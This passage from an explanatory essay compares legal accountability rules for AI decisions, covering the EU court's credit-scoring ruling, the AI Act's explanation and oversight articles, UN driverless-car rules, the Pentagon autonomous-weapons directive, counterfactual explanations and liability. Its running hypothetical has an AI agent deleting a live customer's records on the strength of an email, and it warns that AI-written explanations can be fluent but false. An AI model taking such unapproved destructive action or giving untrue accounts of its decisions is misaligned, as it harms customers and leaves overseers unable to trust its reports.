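The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one that tells the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the invented case, the agency could write, "Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 56 and got the contract." This counterfactual answers the second of the three accountability questions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, states that customers must be able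 to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The weights of a commercial AI model are usually trade secrets too, so this part of the ruling could bring them before a judge, though it doesn't require the judge to have anyone interpret them.

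### Faithfulness without a test

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK one result and the phone operator another, the company has to explain how it arrived at the real one. But the judges didn't adopt the expert's list of other people's scores as a way to check an explanation, and they didn't prescribe another.

This matters little for a scoring formula, since an expert can put CK's data into it and see the result, but it matters much more for an agent built on a language model. Suppose Anna lives in the EU and the deletion cut off the line she uses every day. She could argue that an automated decision had significantly affected her. The log entry "Records removed at customer's request" is concise and intelligible, but it leaves out part of the procedure actually applied if the agent would have kept a live account's records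 after receiving the same email.

A few sentences from a natural language autoencoder would have the same weakness. They would be in plain language, as required, but could easily fail the requirement to be true. With reruns without the email, or with a live account, the company could offer the court a counterfactual and evidence that it was true.

### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds further duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess credit or screen job applicants. Three articles deal with explanation and oversight:

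- **Article 13** protects the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. Developers must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Their instructions must describe its accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, any functions that help explain its output.
- **Article 14** protects against a system running without effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
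- **Article 86** protects the person affected by a decision. That person can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not ban full autonomy outright. It requires human oversight that suits the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so an observer with a stop button may be enough for some systems. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

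A 2026 amendment changed the timetable. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, only days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 13 and 14 are in section 2, but Article 86 is in a different chapter:

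| Article | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14, for listed uses such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Slovenian regulator, in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, confirms the December 2027 date for listed uses.

On this reading, people can already invoke Article 86, but they may find it hard to use. The rules defining high-risk systems are among the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Deployers may also have to explain systems before developers have any duty under Article 13 to help them.

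Article 86 would probably not help Anna in any case, because tidying a customer database is not one of the listed uses. The Act also excludes purely military systems, and most of it does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

An annex to the Act comes closer than any of these articles to requiring access to internals. When a system needs certification by an independent assessor, the assessor can demand the trained model, including its parameters, if every other reasonable way of checking the system proves insufficient. The assessor must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, but does not have to determine how the parameters produce a particular decision.

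### A safety case for a driverless car

Vehicle rules rely more on evidence before release and records afterwards than on explanations of individual decisions. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules apply from level 3 automation upwards, so they also cover cars that need a standby driver.

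The rules exist in two legal forms. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template that a larger group of countries, including the United States and China, have to write into national law themselves. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country that decides it can't do so must notify the UN forum of the reason.

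The start date of the binding version is less clear. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after adoption in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). Foretellix, which sells testing software for automated driving, gives January 2027 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. January is more plausible because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

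The UN rules centre on the *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, the reasoning behind them and supporting evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car stops for people pushing bicycles across a dark road. It would argue that its tests cover the relevant speeds, distances and lighting, and submit results from simulations, test tracks and public roads.

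Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds and mandated no specific technology. A representative of Japan told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

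The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes require manufacturers to set metrics and targets for how much of the expected driving conditions their tests cover. An assessor can reject a safety case if the coverage is too small. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in stressing this, but the quoted wording supports the point.

A safety case explains why the manufacturer believes the car is safe, not why the car took a particular action. Because the rules don't require any specific technology, an end-to-end network could pass if the evidence about its driving is good enough, even if nobody can interpret its activations.

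### Seven seconds before and after

After an event, investigators depend on what the car recorded. According to Sidley, the draft requires the car to store safety-related data, protect them against manipulation, and make them retrievable through an electronic interface. The data must be in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret them.

An amendment of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the event that triggers the recording. In Tempe, the labels that investigators reconstructed began 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a window would have covered the whole sequence. But images don't record how the software classified what was in front of the car. Investigators would also need the other sensor data and the exact software version to replay the drive through the network.

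A proposal from SAE International, listed on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, comes closest to a duty to find causes. If a car had a collision during testing for approval, the manufacturer would have to find and explain the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the problem. The proposal concerns guidance on how to apply the rules. Collisions after approval fall under the ordinary monitoring duties, which require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

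### Weapons that personnel can explain

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, has the most explicit requirement for explainable technology. It requires designers to choose technologies and data that the people responsible can inspect and audit, and that are "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a failure. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this wording was new and links it to the rise of deep learning, whose networks are often hard to explain.

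The requirement applies to technologies and data, not to individual attacks. An engineer might satisfy it by describing how a target-recognition network was built, what data it was trained on and how often it fails, even if nobody can explain why the network selected a particular vehicle.

The directive is better known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise what the US Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither the original directive nor the revision defines "appropriate". The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive excludes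 autonomous cyber capabilities. A software agent built to break into enemy computers would therefore not have to meet the directive's explainability requirement.

All of this is the policy of one government department, which can change it and is not required by it to give an explanation to people injured by a weapon. International rules may eventually go further. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

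The parties agreed to start drafting rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents blocked a stronger mandate. The drafting will also require consensus. The parties have not decided whether the rules will require explanations or whether states will have to obey them.

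### The argument for finding causes

These texts don't settle what accountability should require. One view is that somebody must establish what caused the harmful action. The best argument for it is that people can't reliably prevent the same thing from happening again unless they know the cause. In Tempe, investigators found the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, so Uber knew what to change. An account of the network's internals might also reveal faults that tests of behaviour miss, since two models can pass the same tests but work differently.

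The main objection is that nobody can yet produce such accounts reliably for large networks. In Karvonen and colleagues' trial, tools that read activations did not help predict which details of a prompt mattered. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of what Mythos 5 believed, even though it had built the model and had full access to it. If a law required companies to explain the internal cause of every failure, many would probably submit whatever explanation sounded best, and an AI interpreter could write any number of these.

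That is a strong objection to requiring an account of the internals, but a much weaker one to requiring causal evidence in general, because rerunning the system with one change can provide some of that evidence without anyone examining its activations.

### A counterfactual without opening the black box

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. This should help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Wachter and her colleagues did not think at the time that the GDPR created a binding right to an explanation. The EU court has since held that it does, and has treated a counterfactual as one possible way to satisfy that right.

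Their method searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y)² + Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the person's real data, f is the model and y is the desired output. The first term penalises results that miss y, and the search raises λ until the result is close enough. The second term adds up the changes to each item k, dividing each change by MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on that item.

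The customer who scored 47 can reach 56 by paying her bill or by having lived three years longer at her address. Suppose the median absolute deviation is one bill and four years:

- Paying the bill costs 1/1 = 1.
- Three more years at the address cost 3/4 = 0.75.

The method therefore picks the address, even though she could pay the bill tomorrow. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may not be the most useful one and suggest offering several.

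The best argument for this approach is practical. It requires no access to the model's internals, reveals little about a company's trade secrets and gives people something they can use. It also works for models of any size, because the company only has to run them.

The main objection is that a true counterfactual can leave out what matters most, and whoever selects from several true ones can pick the most convenient. In Tempe, the car would not have hit the woman if she had crossed somewhere else. That is true, but it leaves out the faulty software. Counterfactuals that a person can act on are most useful when the person can apply again, as CK could. They are much less useful to someone whose records an agent has already deleted, or to the family of someone a weapon has killed.

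### Records and liability instead

A third view is that accountability needs good records and a rule about who pays, but no explanation of internals. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as only one way to hold AI accountable, alongside statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. Proponents of liability go further. They argue that if a company has to pay for the harm regardless of why its agent caused it, the victim doesn't need to know why. The company, which is in the best position to prevent harm, then has a financial motive to find out.

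The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive adopts part of this approach for products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product can be liable without being at fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove the defect or its link to the damage, a court can presume the part the victim can't prove, as long as the victim shows that it is likely. An opaque network is therefore a greater legal risk for its maker than for the person it harms.

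But liability works only for harms that the law recognises and money can repair. The directive covers destroyed data, for example, but not if the data was used for professional purposes, so a claim over the phone company's customer records might fail. A company could also treat occasional payments as a normal cost and leave the agent unchanged. Civilians injured by an autonomous weapon in wartime may have no court that will hear their claims.

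Liability also requires its own causal evidence. A court must at least have grounds to believe that the agent deleted the records, rather than an employee or a hacker. It can usually establish this from logs, so this view depends on a duty to keep them.

Records and liability would be Anna's quickest route to compensation, and a counterfactual would let her challenge the claim that she had asked for the deletion. But to protect its next customer with two lines, the company needs to know what caused the deletion, which none of these would necessarily reveal.

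### Five tests for an explanation

The rulings, rules and arguments suggest five tests that an explanation should pass when nobody approved the action in advance. Some are already law for certain decisions, while others are proposals:

| An explanation should be | Status | Basis or nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| true of this case | law in the EU for significant automated decisions | "the procedure and principles actually applied" |
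| causal | proposal, with partial support in law | an EU court may accept a counterfactual; SAE International proposes root-cause analysis for collisions in vehicle testing |
| open to challenge | law in the EU for significant automated decisions | the GDPR right to contest a decision |
| repeatable by an outsider | proposal | courts can obtain trade secrets; the UN rules require retrievable vehicle data |
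| accompanied by a known error rate | proposal | US federal judges may consider it when they admit expert evidence |

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors judges may consider when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. The ruling doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation, but an expert who testified in federal court about a network's activations could expect to be asked about the error rate of the method used to interpret them.

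EU law already requires an explanation to be true and open to challenge, but it gives courts no standard way to check whether the explanation is true. This gap is serious for explanations written by AI. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with reasons. A customer who receives a fluent but false account may think it settles the matter and never use the right to contest it. An outsider who can repeat the test doesn't have to judge the account by how convincing it sounds.

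In practice, repeating the decision requires access to the model as well as a log. If the phone company rents the model from a developer who has since withdrawn that version, an expert working for Anna can't rerun the decision, even if the company's own records are complete. A rule that required companies to keep logs but not to keep access to the model would therefore fail this test.

The error rate has two parts, one for the result and one for the method. Suppose the agent deletes Anna's records in all 30 reruns with her email and in none of the 30 without it. The true rate of deletion without the email could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. A court can take that uncertainty into account, as it does with other measurements. It also needs to know how often reruns of this kind give the wrong answer in cases where the cause is known. A rerun could go wrong, for instance,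 if the restored database differs from the original.

A description of the agent's activations would do worse. The known error rates for claims about the input are far too high for such claims to serve as evidence by themselves. The error rate for claims about why a model acted is unknown, so the description would fail this test even if it happened to be right about Anna.
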